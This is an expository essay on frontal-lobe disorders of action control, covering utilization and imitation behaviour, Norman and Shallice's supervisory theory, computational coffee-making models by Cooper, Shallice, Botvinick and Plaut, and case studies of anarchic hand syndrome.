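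Flanagan and colleagues argue that neither study could have settled the matter. In one, only four patients showed any dependency, and only one of them had a theory-of-mind deficit. In the other, most of the frontal patients did about as well as healthy people on the theory-of-mind tests, so there was little impairment to relate to dependency.

They also object that neither test involves people interacting with one another, which is what the social hypothesis is about. One test asks people to choose the picture that best completes a cartoon. For example, a prisoner who has been sawing through his bars might next make a rope out of clothes. The other test asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes.

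Flanagan's team used a test of social blunders instead. The 32 patients with frontotemporal dementia read short stories, decided whether somebody had committed a faux pas, and answered questions about what the characters had intended and how the victim felt. The researchers combined the answers about intention and feeling into a mental attribution score, which they entered into a statistical model with eleven executive and attention measures.

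No measure predicted utilization. This is weak evidence against both accounts, because so few patients used objects that there was little variation to explain.

Imitation was more common, and the model accounted for 64% of the variation in it. After correction for multiple comparisons, four predictors remained: two scores from the card-sorting test, performance on a sequence of three hand movements, and mental attribution. The number of sorting rules the patients found was the most important predictor, and mental attribution the least. Mental attribution did not correlate with the executive measures, so Flanagan and colleagues doubt that poor executive control explains both the imitation and the trouble with reading intentions. They conclude that both accounts are partly right.

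That conclusion needs some caution. The software selected the model's predictors from twelve candidates using data from only 32 patients, so the model probably fits these patients better than it would fit others.

The published coefficients are also puzzling. The imitation scale runs from 0 to 3, with 3 for normal behaviour. The coefficient is positive for repeating old errors in card sorting and negative for mental attribution. Read literally, patients who made more of these errors imitated less, and patients who were better at judging intentions imitated more, the opposite of what the two accounts predict. But the software prepares the data automatically and may have recoded some variables, in which case the signs don't mean this. The study is therefore better evidence that both abilities are connected with imitation than of how they are connected.

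*Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage* reports experiments with F.K., who showed both utilization behaviour and action disorganization. He saw a cue and then searched a display for a target. The cue was irrelevant to the search, and F.K. could repeat the instructions, but he often responded to the item that matched the cue instead of the target.

He made this mistake less often when the delay between the cue and the search was longer. If he had misunderstood what the experimenters wanted, a longer delay should not have helped, whereas activation left over from the cue could plausibly have faded. Balani, Soto and Humphreys (2012) later reported, in *Separating top-down and bottom-up cueing of attention from response inhibition*, that F.K. also had trouble inhibiting a response once a cue had drawn his attention and activated that response. These results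 show that a patient with utilization behaviour can have a problem of control that has little to do with working out what other people want, although choosing an item in a display is very different from pouring a glass of water.

### What imitation adds

The supervisory account looks weakest on imitation. It explains utilization as an overlearned action triggered by a familiar object. As Besnard and colleagues point out, this doesn't obviously cover imitation. In Flanagan's study the clinicians clapped, slapped their thighs with both hands and gave a military salute. Most people know how to do these things, but few have learned to slap their thighs in response to seeing someone else do it.

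Norman and Shallice's account could be extended to cover imitation. Iaccarino and colleagues mention work linking imitation to mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If seeing a gesture activates the matching movement in everybody, a weakened supervisory system might fail to suppress it. But this adds an assumption about how gestures activate schemas, one that Norman and Shallice did not need for objects.

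The social hypothesis explains imitation more naturally. A doctor who suddenly salutes during an examination is behaving very strangely, and a patient could reasonably guess that the doctor wants the salute copied. Flanagan and colleagues add that their patients had already had to copy gestures and repeat words in other parts of the assessment, which may have taught them that the clinician wanted them to copy.

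What happened after the clinicians told patients to stop imitating them is harder to explain with the social hypothesis. Of the 13 imitators, 8 stopped but began again after a short interruption. The clinician had already told them what to do, so misreading the clinician's intentions doesn't explain much about why they resumed. They may have forgotten the instruction, or remembered it and failed to act on it.

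The social hypothesis also has difficulty explaining L.E., who used objects that nobody had presented to him while he was doing a task he had explicitly been asked to do. He could have taken the mere presence of objects in a doctor's office as a request, but the hypothesis would then explain his behaviour by the objects and his failure to disregard them, which is roughly what the supervisory account does.

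Reports from home suggest that imitation and utilization may need different explanations. Flanagan and colleagues note that clinicians who test patients with frontotemporal dementia detect imitation more readily than utilization, while utilization comes up more often in the histories carers give. This makes sense if imitation depends on having an examiner to copy and utilization depends mainly on objects, which are available at home without an examiner offering them. Carers may also notice a relative using things at the wrong time more easily than they notice one copying a gesture. Filming patients alone in a room with a few everyday objects would test the social hypothesis more directly, since it predicts that most of them would leave the objects alone.

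## Simulated brain damage in a model of making coffee

Shallice's team attributed L.E.'s behaviour to a weakened supervisory system, but the theory behind this explanation existed only in words. Nobody knew whether schemas competing as it describes would produce sensible behaviour, or whether weakening the influence of goals would lead to anything like utilization behaviour. To find out, Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, built a computer model that makes instant coffee from the items on a simulated breakfast tray. They damaged the model in specific ways and compared the results with patients' mistakes.

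### Competition and bias

The lower level of Norman and Shallice's two-level theory is contention scheduling, an automatic competition among schemas that can run most routine behaviour by itself. When someone drives to work, for example, the driving schema activates the schemas for steering, braking and overtaking. Trigger conditions determine when to brake, so a red light gives the braking schema the extra activation it needs.

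Schemas inhibit one another when they need the same resources. When someone types "very", for example, the schemas for "v" and "r" compete because they need the same finger, but the right hand can move towards the "y" in the meantime. Inhibition tends to magnify small differences, so that a slightly more active schema gains a larger advantage. A selected schema generally controls behaviour until it achieves its goal or something blocks it or switches it off.

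The upper level, the supervisory system, monitors what is going on and raises or lowers the activation of particular schemas. It never selects an action directly. Its bias is one influence among several, so a strong enough trigger can outweigh it. In the Stroop test, for instance, the written word interferes with naming the ink colour. One of the two psychologists had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but after a brief lapse of attention he found he had eaten the cake.

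Norman and Shallice list five situations in which the competition is likely to go wrong without this bias:

- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting, when an action already in progress has gone wrong
- performing a new or poorly learned sequence of actions
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

Supervisory control is slow and makes skilled action less smooth, so using it is a disadvantage when competition between action schemas would have selected the right action without it.

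The theory predicts that frontal damage can cause two seemingly opposite problems. If one schema is much more active than the rest, the patient will have trouble switching away from it, as when people keep sorting cards by a rule that no longer applies. If several schemas are about equally active, the patient will be easily distracted.

But behaviour like L.E.'s, and many everyday slips, occur during routine activities, which contention scheduling is supposed to handle without the supervisory system. The neuropsychologist Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues objected that blaming these errors on that system was unprincipled. They thought the errors could come from faulty top-down control within the routine system, and that the routine system had to represent goals. Cooper and Shallice built both ideas into their model.

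### The activation rule

Every schema in the model has an activation between 0 and 1. It rests at 0.10 and takes control when its activation exceeds 0.60. On each cycle of the simulation, the model updates a running total for the schema:

running total = 0.8 × previous total + c × competition + (1 − c) × outside input + noise

competition = s × own activation − (1 − s) × rivals' activation above rest

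outside input = w × input from above + (1 − w) × input from the environment

An S-shaped curve then converts the running total into an activation. The letters c, s and w stand for weights between 0 and 1.

The 0.8 is persistence, the share of the previous total that carries over to the next cycle. Without persistence, activations tend to swing between extremes.

Self-excitation is the schema's own activation feeding back into it, which helps a leading schema stay ahead. Once the schema has achieved all its subgoals, this term becomes negative, so the schema suppresses itself and a rival can take over. Lateral inhibition is the amount subtracted because of rival schemas, and it grows as they become more active.

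Input from above is 1 if the supervisory system directly triggers the schema's goal. Otherwise it comes from a larger schema already in control, and equals that schema's activation divided by the number of its subgoals. It is 0 if no larger schema is in control, the goal has already been met, or something else has to happen first.

Input from the environment depends on how active the representations of suitable objects are. An active schema also excites the representations of objects it could use, so the representation of a spoon and the schema for using it can increase each other's activation. Noise is a very small random amount that breaks ties and makes one run differ from the next.

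### A worked example

A patient who is supposed to be writing down answers might have a glass of water in front of him and a pen off to one side. Writing and drinking both require him to pick something up with his right hand, so the two schemas compete.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the persistence, the resting activation and the threshold, which come from the published simulations. Writing receives 1 from above and drinking receives 0. The glass is more noticeable than the pen, so the environment contributes 0.8 to drinking and 0.2 to writing. Both c and s are 0.5, there is no noise, and the S-shaped curve is 1/(1 + 9e^(−2x)), where x is the running total.

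If w is 0.80, the outside input is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.84 for writing and 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 for drinking. If w falls to 0.30, the inputs become 0.44 for writing and 0.56 for drinking.

| Condition | Outside input to writing | Outside input to drinking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Writing takes control on cycle 4, at 0.68 to 0.13 |
| w = 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Drinking takes control on cycle 7, at 0.61 to 0.38 |
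| w = 0.80, but no input from above | 0.04 | 0.16 | Neither takes control; drinking levels off at about 0.47 |

When w is 0.30, the patient drinks. The supervisory system supports writing as strongly as before, but its support counts for less.

Removing the input from above entirely stops the patient from writing but doesn't make him drink, because the glass isn't a strong enough trigger by itself. Lowering w does make him drink, partly because the two weights add up to 1, so the environment has more influence. With the input removed, a more tempting object could still trigger an action, but losing the influence of a goal doesn't guarantee that the patient will act on whatever is in view. This might partly explain why so many patients with frontal damage leave objects alone.

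### Where the goals are

The original theory had no separate goals in contention scheduling and left them to the supervisory system. In the 2000 model, goals form layers between larger and smaller schemas. A goal is a condition that may or may not be true of the world, such as the coffee being sweet. Any one of several schemas can achieve it, such as adding sugar from a bowl or adding it from a packet. Each schema has its own subgoals, such as having a teaspoon in hand, and all of them must be met.

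These goals have no activation, so they can't be strong or weak. They determine which schemas compete, because schemas compete when they serve the same goal, as two ways of sweetening coffee do. Goals also help control when top-down input reaches a schema, and they determine when an action ends. The model marks each subgoal as achieved when it completes the corresponding step, and it inhibits the larger schema once no subgoals are left.

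The goals therefore help select and end actions, but they do very little to correct them. The model defines a goal as a state of the world but mostly uses it to track which steps are finished. It marks a subgoal as achieved when the schema for that step stops controlling action, without checking the state of the mug. A pour that missed the mug would apparently still count as a success. Cooper and Shallice describe this mechanism as deliberately naive and assign more sophisticated monitoring to the supervisory system, which the model leaves out.

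### Lowering the influence from above

The simulated tray holds 13 objects, including a salt packet, a cereal bowl and a glass of juice, which are not needed to make coffee. The undamaged model typically makes the coffee in 12 actions. It tears open the coffee packet, pours the contents into the mug, adds a spoonful of sugar, and then adds milk.

Cooper and Shallice damaged the model by varying w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 50 attempts at each setting. The model was error-free only when w was between 0.75 and 0.95. Making coffee without errors therefore seems to need some influence from the environment as well as a good deal of top-down influence.

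Below 0.35, the environment controlled the model's behaviour entirely. The model mostly picked up and put down one object, such as a spoon or a sugar packet, over and over. Cooper and Shallice note that this resembles L.E.'s behaviour.

The resemblance is only partial, though. The model's repetitive handling matches L.E.'s toying but not his coherent activity with irrelevant objects.

A single weight, w, controls both how strongly the supervisory system influences the schemas and how strongly large schemas influence the smaller ones that make them up. Lowering it weakens current goals, but it also breaks skilled actions into pieces. A patient who hangs a picture that nobody wanted hung has apparently lost supervisory control over the schemas but kept the control that large schemas have over smaller ones. A model would probably need separate weights for the two influences to reproduce this.

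The model's behaviour was closer to the misplaced use of an object when self-excitation was too strong and input from above was intact. It sometimes picked up the sugar bowl and drank from it before making the coffee. Cooper and Shallice treat this as a capture error, a slip in which an unintended action that suits the surroundings replaces the intended one. Healthy people make such slips too. One man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening boots.

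Making self-excitation too weak mainly delayed the model's first action. In a version of the task that left the order of the ingredients open, the average time before the first action rose from about 113 cycles to 1,439, while the rest of the task took only slightly longer (445 cycles instead of 390). People with Parkinson's disease can similarly be very slow to start an action but carry on fairly normally afterwards. Different kinds of damage to the model therefore have recognisably different effects, which is some reason to take the model seriously.

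### Comparison with H.H.'s breakfasts

Cooper and Shallice were mainly interested in action disorganization. They compared the model with H.H., a patient with damage to the medial surfaces of both frontal lobes, mostly on the right. Schwartz and her colleagues had filmed him at 28 breakfasts. He put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, although he had no trouble recognising objects.

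The researchers counted how many of H.H.'s actions did not contribute to the next essential step of making coffee. The proportion was usually between 20% and 50%, and he took from 10 to 40 actions. The model came closest to this when w was about 0.60 to 0.62, some way below the normal range. Its behaviour also varied a lot between attempts at the same setting, as H.H.'s did from day to day.

This supports the view that weakened control from above can disorganise routine action, but the model's errors didn't match H.H.'s well. H.H. often used the wrong object, while the model was almost never scored as doing so. Some of its substitutions were scored as other errors, however. When w was between 0.65 and 0.75, the model would pick up the sugar packet, for example, while carrying out the schema for adding milk. An observer would record this as repeating the sugar step and leaving out the milk.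 Cooper and Shallice could recognise the substitution only by looking at the model's internal state.

The same attempts could also look normal or disordered depending on the scoring system. One system detected few problems once w was above 0.57, while a more detailed one detected errors at values of w up to 0.75. A similar problem affects studies of patients, whose internal states nobody can inspect.

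Two other patients repeated actions in different ways. H.G. would repeat a single action, such as cutting sticky tape, many times in a row. F.K. tended to repeat steps he had already completed, such as adding milk to a cup of tea. Lowering w produced repetitions like H.G.'s but not like F.K.'s. Cooper and Shallice suggest that errors like F.K.'s would require a fault in keeping track of which goals have been achieved. If so, a patient could repeat a completed step even when his goals influenced his actions strongly enough.

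### Three kinds of damage compared

The 2000 simulations implied that utilization and disorganised action differ mainly in severity, because both resulted from lowering w, one by a little and the other by a lot. Later simulations changed this conclusion. Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living*, compared three kinds of damage to a model of this type.

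The researchers accounted for utilization behaviour by reducing top-down input in the model and increasing the influence of the environment. Action disorganization fitted better with a general disturbance of schema activation, which they modelled as excessive noise. They suggested that a third disorder, ideational apraxia, comes from a disturbance in how objects trigger schemas. People with ideational apraxia make similar mistakes in everyday tasks, but often after damage further back, on the left side of the brain.

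Changing the balance fits the patients better than adding noise, because their errors differ in kind and not only in severity. It gives the surroundings special influence over behaviour, whereas noise would only disrupt the order of actions and the choice of objects.

The simulation is weaker evidence that the brain contains the model's parts. The researchers knew what the disorders looked like before they chose the damage, and a model with several adjustable weights can produce many patterns. A stronger test would be to predict something that nobody had yet observed in patients. Cooper and colleagues derived several predictions about how action disorganization and ideational apraxia should differ.

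### A network with no schemas

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, instead modelled coffee-making by training a neural network, a set of simple units whose connections change with experience. They gave it no units for schemas or goals.

On each step, the network receives a description of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, then produces an action, such as pouring or turning to look at the spoon. A layer of internal units lies between the input and the output. These units feed back into one another, so their state on each step carries some information about earlier steps.

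The network needs this memory because the same scene can call for different actions. Both just before and just after stirring, it has a spoon in hand and is looking at a cup of brown liquid, but after stirring it should turn to the sugar. Only its internal state can distinguish the two situations.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of making coffee, which differed in the order of the sugar and cream and in whether the sugar came from a bowl or a packet. They also trained it on two versions of making tea and on 267 single-step examples of actions that were possible in different scenes. At every step the network predicted the next action, and the training procedure adjusted the connections according to how wrong the prediction was.

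To simulate damage, they added random noise to the information that the internal units carried from one step to the next. A little noise represented distraction in a healthy person, and more noise represented brain damage. The resulting errors resembled both everyday slips and the errors patients make. The network therefore needed only one kind of disruption, whereas the 2000 model needed different adjustments for different slips.

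Whether the network represents goals depends partly on what counts as a goal. In some runs, an instruction to make coffee or tea was present only on the first step. After that, the internal units had to retain information about which drink was being made, and this information affected which actions followed. But the network learned to retain it as part of learning to predict the next action. It has no separate representation of the coffee being sweet, so it has nothing to compare with the contents of the mug.

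### Whether routine action needs separate goals

One of Botvinick and Plaut's several objections to hierarchies of schemas is about learning. To learn a schema for adding sugar, a person would first have to know where adding sugar begins and ends, but recognising those boundaries can depend on knowing the sequence. The 2000 model avoids this problem because its makers supplied the schemas. They also supplied the rules about what has to happen before each step, so Botvinick and Plaut complained that part of the ability to be explained was built into the model.

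Another objection concerns a waiter who serves three regular customers. One takes no sugar in coffee, one takes one scoop, and one takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, it can't easily vary with the customer. If he has a separate schema for each amount, the model leaves out almost everything the three versions of the task have in common. A network can represent the versions as overlapping patterns that differ only where they need to.

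In 2006, Cooper and Shallice replied with arguments and new simulations meant to expose problems in the network. They concluded that people's routine behaviour is too flexible to explain without schemas and goals that are explicit, hierarchical and causally effective. Botvinick and Plaut responded in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of how the network was built for fundamental problems with the theory.

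That reply is partly convincing, because the failure of one small network doesn't show that every network without explicit goals would fail. But it also makes the theory harder to test, unless its defenders say which features of the network are essential. Cooper and Shallice needed to do the same for their theory, and they labelled some of its assumptions as core and others as open to change, which at least makes it clearer what would count against it.

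Others have tried to keep the distributed network but change how it learns. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises Botvinick and Plaut's version for its implausible training and for failing to explain why human behaviour is directed at goals. It proposes to fix both problems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But Millikan's example of the rewarded blinks suggests that rewards alone may not be enough.

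*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures quite readily when circumstances changed, and in which their choice of action depended on more than how often steps had occurred together. These results are hard to explain with a theory based only on learned associations between steps. They aren't decisive, because people may have noticed the change and begun to act deliberately, and the dispute is about what people do when they aren't acting deliberately.

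A better test would keep people too busy to think about the routine. Suppose a participant makes coffee while holding a demanding conversation, and another person openly sweetens the mug. If the goal of having sweet coffee controls the routine, the participant should tend to leave out the sugar. If learned sequences control it, the participant should usually add sugar anyway, unless they have practised with mugs that are already sweet.

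The 2000 model would probably fail this test too. It records only the steps it has completed itself, and Cooper and Shallice acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish subgoals that the environment can make unnecessary from those that are always essential. If distracted people left out the sugar, that would be evidence that the routine system has goals it checks against the world, and neither program has such goals.

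Another experiment could test whether people transfer a new method from one task to another. For example, they might learn to sweeten tea with syrup and later find no sugar when making coffee. If both routines contain the same goal of making the drink sweet, people should use the syrup in coffee straight away. The network might also do this, because it learned to add sugar in both tasks and could reuse what they share. To distinguish the two theories, researchers would therefore have to work out in advance what each predicts about how much practice people need and whether the new method carries over to drinks that have little else in common with tea.

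## Patients with an anarchic hand

Most people with utilization behaviour accept what they have done, so it is hard to know whether they had a different goal that failed to control them or no other goal at all. This is much clearer in people with an anarchic hand. They say what they want and often act on it with one hand, but they can't stop the other hand.

In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) recalls taking one such patient, Mrs G.P., to dinner with her family. While they were discussing her condition, her left hand picked up leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her any more, the hand grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and in the struggle the ice cream fell on the floor. She apologised profusely and said the hand had a mind of its own.

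Putting food in one's mouth is normal at dinner, but people don't normally eat fish bones. The patient's movement seems to have depended on whether something that looked edible was within reach, and hardly at all on whether she wanted it.

Mrs G.C. had the same trouble with her right hand. An artery in her brain had burst, and an operation to clip it two days later caused a stroke. *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand: a longitudinal study* (Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler, 1991) reports damage to her corpus callosum and both frontal lobes, reaching the medial surface on the left. She often complained that her hand did what it wanted. She tried to control it by hitting it violently or talking to it angrily.

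*Post‑stroke disorders of ownership and agency, alien/anarchic hand syndrome* (Cardile, Campana and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman followed for 18 months after a stroke. Her left hand grasped objects and groped repeatedly at her clothes and bed linen. Once, in hospital, she began to strangle herself, and immediately reported that her left hand had acted against her will. She held the hand down or spoke to it as if it were another person.

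Four weeks after the stroke, she had some difficulty with drawing and with noticing things on her left. But her language, memory and reasoning were normal, so general confusion is a poor explanation of what she said about the hand. After 18 months she grasped things involuntarily only now and then, though still on most days, for example during meals. Her attempts to prevent it only partly worked.

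These women's actions are better evidence of their goals than their statements are. G.P. used her right hand to undo what her left hand was doing, and G.C. struck the hand she couldn't control. A person can therefore represent a goal and act on it with one hand while it has little influence over the other. In Cooper and Shallice's model, this would be like lowering w, the weight given to input from above, for one hand only.

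### Anarchic and alien hands

The name "alien hand" originally referred to a failure to recognise one's own hand. In 1972, Brion and Jedynak described four patients who did not recognise one of their hands when they held it in the other, out of sight. They called this *la main étrangère*, the foreign hand. None of the four made abnormal movements.

According to MedLink's *Alien hand syndrome*, Bogen translated the phrase as "alien hand" in 1979 and used it for a mild conflict between the hands in patients who had had surgery on the corpus callosum. Goldberg and colleagues then applied the term to stroke patients in 1981. The term had originally referred to a hand that moved normally but that patients failed to recognise, and it came to mean one they recognised but couldn't control.

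Della Sala and his colleagues proposed "anarchic hand" for the disorder of control and wanted to keep "alien hand" for the original disorder. Aboitiz, Carrasco and colleagues (2003) report in *The alien hand syndrome* that Bogen himself later switched to "anarchic hand". Many other researchers, including McBride and colleagues, did not switch.

Cardile and colleagues reviewed 42 published stroke patients who had lost control of a hand. They ignored the original diagnoses and classified the patients by whether they recognised the hand as their own. The 34 who did counted as having an anarchic hand, and the other 8 as having an alien hand. But even these eight differ from Brion and Jedynak's patients, whose hands never moved by themselves.

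Other patients have corticobasal degeneration, a progressive brain disease in which an arm may float upwards with no apparent aim. The review *Alien hand phenomena* treats these cases as unrelated to those that follow damage to the corpus callosum or the medial frontal lobe.

### Frontal, callosal and posterior forms

Researchers also divide anarchic hand by the site of the damage, because different sites tend to produce different movements.

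| Form | Usual damage | Typical movements |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Supplementary motor area, anterior cingulate cortex and nearby regions | Grasping, groping and compulsive handling of tools |
| Callosal | Corpus callosum | One hand interferes with the other or undoes what it has done |
| Posterior | Parietal cortex, sometimes with the neighbouring occipital cortex | Floating upwards, repetitive movements and clutching one's own body |

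The frontal form is the one that most resembles utilization behaviour. In the callosal form, the other hand's actions may be the trigger. Aboitiz and colleagues mention patients who put clothes on with the right hand and pulled them off with the left. Another patient had trouble watching television because his left hand pressed a different button as soon as his right hand had chosen a channel.

One explanation is that the hemisphere controlling the intended hand normally inhibits the other hemisphere through the corpus callosum. Without this inhibition, both hemispheres take up the task. The psychologist Alan Parkin proposed that this happens mostly when more than one action is possible, such as opening or closing a bottle.

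If Parkin is right, the left hand may change the channel because the right hemisphere has selected a different goal. Nishikawa and colleagues described three patients with callosal damage who couldn't carry out whole-body actions because a competing intention arose. A goal can therefore control even an unwanted movement, which makes callosal cases weaker evidence about what objects can trigger without a goal.

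The three forms overlap a good deal. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms* (Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2021) describes BG, a 71-year-old woman with damage towards the back of the right hemisphere. Her left hand wandered in the air, as expected in the posterior form. But it also grasped nearby objects, as in the frontal form, and blocked her right hand, as in the callosal form.

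VR, a 47-year-old woman, had damage at the front of the brain. *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2015) first reported her case, and *Anarchy in the brain* (Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues, 2024) compared her with BG and a third patient. During one examination, VR's left hand went into the pocket of the doctor's white coat. It also grasped objects and did not release them, so she had to prise them out with her right hand. But for a time her left arm also floated upwards, which doctors usually see only after damage further back.

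### Goldberg's two systems

Goldberg distinguishes a medial system for internally generated actions from a lateral system for actions prompted by the surroundings. This distinction could explain the frontal form. Each hemisphere has both systems, and the medial one, centred on the supplementary motor area, normally inhibits the lateral one, centred on the premotor cortex.

Suppose a stroke destroys the left supplementary motor area, which normally inhibits the lateral system in the left hemisphere. That system mainly controls the right hand, so without the inhibition, a cup within reach can trigger the right hand to grasp it. The medial system in the right hemisphere still works, so the left hand does what the person intends.

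Della Sala supports this account with an experiment by Mushiake and colleagues (1991), who trained monkeys to press buttons in a particular order. The monkeys either followed lights that indicated each button in turn or pressed the buttons from memory. The movements were the same, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys relied on memory, and cells in the premotor cortex were more active when they followed the lights.

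The experiment distinguishes movements guided by lights from movements guided by memory, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing actions with a goal from actions without one. A monkey following the lights presumably wanted the reward just as much, and a monkey pressing buttons from memory may have been acting out of habit. The medial system can explain an anarchic hand only if it also carries the influence of what the person wants. Della Sala suggests that the supplementary motor area may turn intentions into actions, but Mushiake's results don't establish this.

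The patients provide more direct support. In 1994, Della Sala and colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases and found that most of the patients had damage to the medial surface of the frontal lobe opposite the affected hand.

The main rival explanation, that damage to the corpus callosum alone causes anarchic hand, does not account for right-handed patients with an anarchic right hand, such as G.C. In right-handed people, the left hemisphere does most of the planning of skilled action, so cutting it off from the right hemisphere should leave only the left hand without guidance. All 42 patients in Cardile and colleagues' review were right-handed, yet 23 of them had lost control of the right hand.

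The same review, however, makes it harder to attribute the syndrome to damage in the supplementary motor area alone. The corpus callosum was damaged in 33 of the 42 patients, and only two had damage confined to the frontal lobe. Testing Goldberg's model requires patients who have lost one supplementary motor area and nothing else, and such patients are rare. Later researchers have instead used reaction times to measure how strongly objects influence an anarchic hand.

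### C.U., who had damage on both sides

If losing one supplementary motor area (SMA) releases one hand from control, losing both should release both hands. In *Utilisation Behaviour Consequent to Bilateral SMA Softening*, Boccardi, Della Sala and colleagues (2002) describe C.U., a patient who lost both areas in a stroke. His right anterior cerebral artery was missing, and three branches of the left one apparently supplied both hemispheres, which would explain why the stroke damaged both sides.

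C.U. had severe utilization behaviour. During one test he noticed an apple and a knife on a corner of the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner asked why, he said it was there. He agreed that he had just finished a meal and that the apple probably belonged to the examiner. Another time, the examiner put his wallet on the table while adjusting a camera. C.U. took out the credit cards and read the national insurance number aloud. When asked whose wallet it was, he correctly said it was the examiner's and kept looking through it.

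So C.U. knew the facts that would have stopped most people, but knowing them didn't change what he did. He eventually showed no sign of frontal damage on psychological tests. This agrees with the finding by Besnard's group that utilization behaviour is largely unrelated to scores on executive tests.

Della Sala concludes that damage to one supplementary motor area causes anarchic hand, while damage to both causes utilization behaviour, which would then be a double anarchic hand. G.C.'s case is consistent with this, because she had damage to both frontal lobes but the damage affected the medial surface only on the left.

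Other patients fit this pattern less well. Several of Lhermitte's patients used objects after damage to only one frontal lobe, and utilization behaviour can also follow a stroke in the thalamus. Utilization behaviour therefore does not require the loss of both supplementary motor areas, although damage elsewhere might disconnect them. Losing one area also does not reliably cause utilization behaviour in one hand. VR's lesion included part of the right supplementary motor area, and her left hand grasped and groped, but Pacella and colleagues never saw her use an object inappropriately.

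The patients' experience of their actions is a bigger problem. If C.U. had two anarchic hands, he should have complained about both. With neither hand under control, he might have lacked G.P.'s ability to restrain one hand with the other, but he could still have apologised or looked alarmed. Instead the examiner's questions left him slightly baffled, while his wife found his behaviour embarrassing.

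Della Sala answers that someone with an anarchic hand still has half of the medial system, which gives some access to what they intended, whereas C.U. had lost all of it and so noticed no conflict. This may be right, but it requires the medial system to have a second function. The damage would then have freed both of C.U.'s hands and also removed his intentions, or his awareness of them, leaving him nothing to judge his hands' actions against.

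A loss of intentions has some independent support. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out that Lhermitte's patients were inert and apathetic when nothing around them prompted an action, whereas people with an anarchic hand can still plan an action and carry it out with the other hand. She concludes that patients with utilization behaviour have lost the ability to form intentions of their own, so the actions their surroundings prompt don't conflict with anything they intend. Theories of why people disown their actions differ on whether these intentions come from the supplementary motor area or a separate system.

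### Letting go on command

Patient M.A. had an anarchic left hand. When an examiner asked him to grip the examiner's fingers tightly, he did, but then could not let go, however hard he tried. When the examiner ordered him to let go, he released them at once. Pacherie takes this observation from a 2005 study by Kritikos, Breen and Mattingley.

M.A. clearly wanted to release the fingers, and his hand was able to open, but the connection between wanting to end the action and ending it failed. On Goldberg's model, the order may have reached the hand through the lateral system, which responds to outside events, while M.A.'s own decision depended on the damaged medial system. Pacherie suggests that these patients rely too heavily on social cues as well as on objects.

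Similarly, in Flanagan and colleagues' study of dementia, most of the patients who used objects stopped when the clinician told them to. But those patients had shown no wish to stop before then, whereas M.A. had been trying to.

This brief observation of one man can't support much by itself. An involuntary grip can loosen from one moment to the next, so the order may have come just as M.A.'s grip would have loosened anyway. The evidence would be more convincing if the examiner had repeated the test many times and, on half of the trials, M.A. had announced his own decision to let go.

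Aboitiz and colleagues describe a patient with nearly the opposite problem. She had a haemorrhage in the corpus callosum. When an examiner told her to make a movement with one hand, the other hand made it while the correct one stayed still. This happened whichever hand the examiner named, and sometimes the examiners had to hold the wrong hand down. But she used the correct hand when she moved spontaneously or copied someone else.

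M.A. could end an action on command but not by his own decision. This woman could choose which hand to start an action with when she acted spontaneously, but couldn't do so properly on command. Together, the two cases suggest that instructions and a person's own intentions reach the hand partly by different routes. The comparison is loose, though, because ending an action is a different task from choosing which hand to start one with.

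### Brain activity during unwilled movements

In *Moving with or without will* (2007), Assal, Schwartz and Vuilleumier used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow, to compare a man's willed and unwilled movements. According to Fox News' *Brain glitch spurs alien hand syndrome doctors find*, the researchers strapped down his arms, out of his sight, and scanned him while he rested and while he deliberately moved each hand. While he rested, the fingers of his left hand slowly flexed and relaxed by themselves.

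These unwilled movements activated only the right primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles on the left side of the body. When he moved the left hand deliberately, the premotor cortex and part of the left frontal lobe were also active. Activity in the right primary motor cortex was identical in both cases (Medical Xpress, 2007). Apparently the motor cortex can produce a movement without much of the other brain activity that accompanies an intended movement.

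The supplementary motor areas on both sides were also more active when he deliberately moved the left hand than when he moved the right. The researchers took this to mean that moving the affected hand required more preparation and control.

The scans are weaker evidence about movements that objects trigger. The man's unwilled movements produced no detectable activity in the premotor cortex, which drives an anarchic hand according to Goldberg's model. However, his fingers were flexing with nothing to hold, and the model gives no particular reason to expect premotor activity in that case. A hand reaching for an ice cream has to be guided to the ice cream's location, which must involve more of the brain than the motor cortex. Scanning a patient whose hand grasps at objects would be a better test, but a difficult one, because the patient has to lie still.

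### Which damage leads to lasting symptoms

Many patients recover within weeks, so doctors would like to know early who will not. Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed in their 1991 report on G.C. that damage to the corpus callosum alone causes a short-lived disorder, and that a lasting one also requires damage to the medial frontal lobe.

Cardile and colleagues found broadly the same in their review. Doctors had followed 15 of the 42 patients for at least six months, and 13 of these still had symptoms, though some had improved. In nine of the 13, the damage included both the corpus callosum and frontal or fronto-parietal cortex. Cardile and colleagues' own patient, who was still grasping things after 18 months, had damage along most of the corpus callosum and on the right medial frontal surface.

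Cardile and colleagues suggest that other pathways can compensate for damage to one site, but not for damage to both. For example, if the right supplementary motor area is damaged, the left one might help control the left hand through the corpus callosum, but it couldn't if the stroke had also cut that connection.

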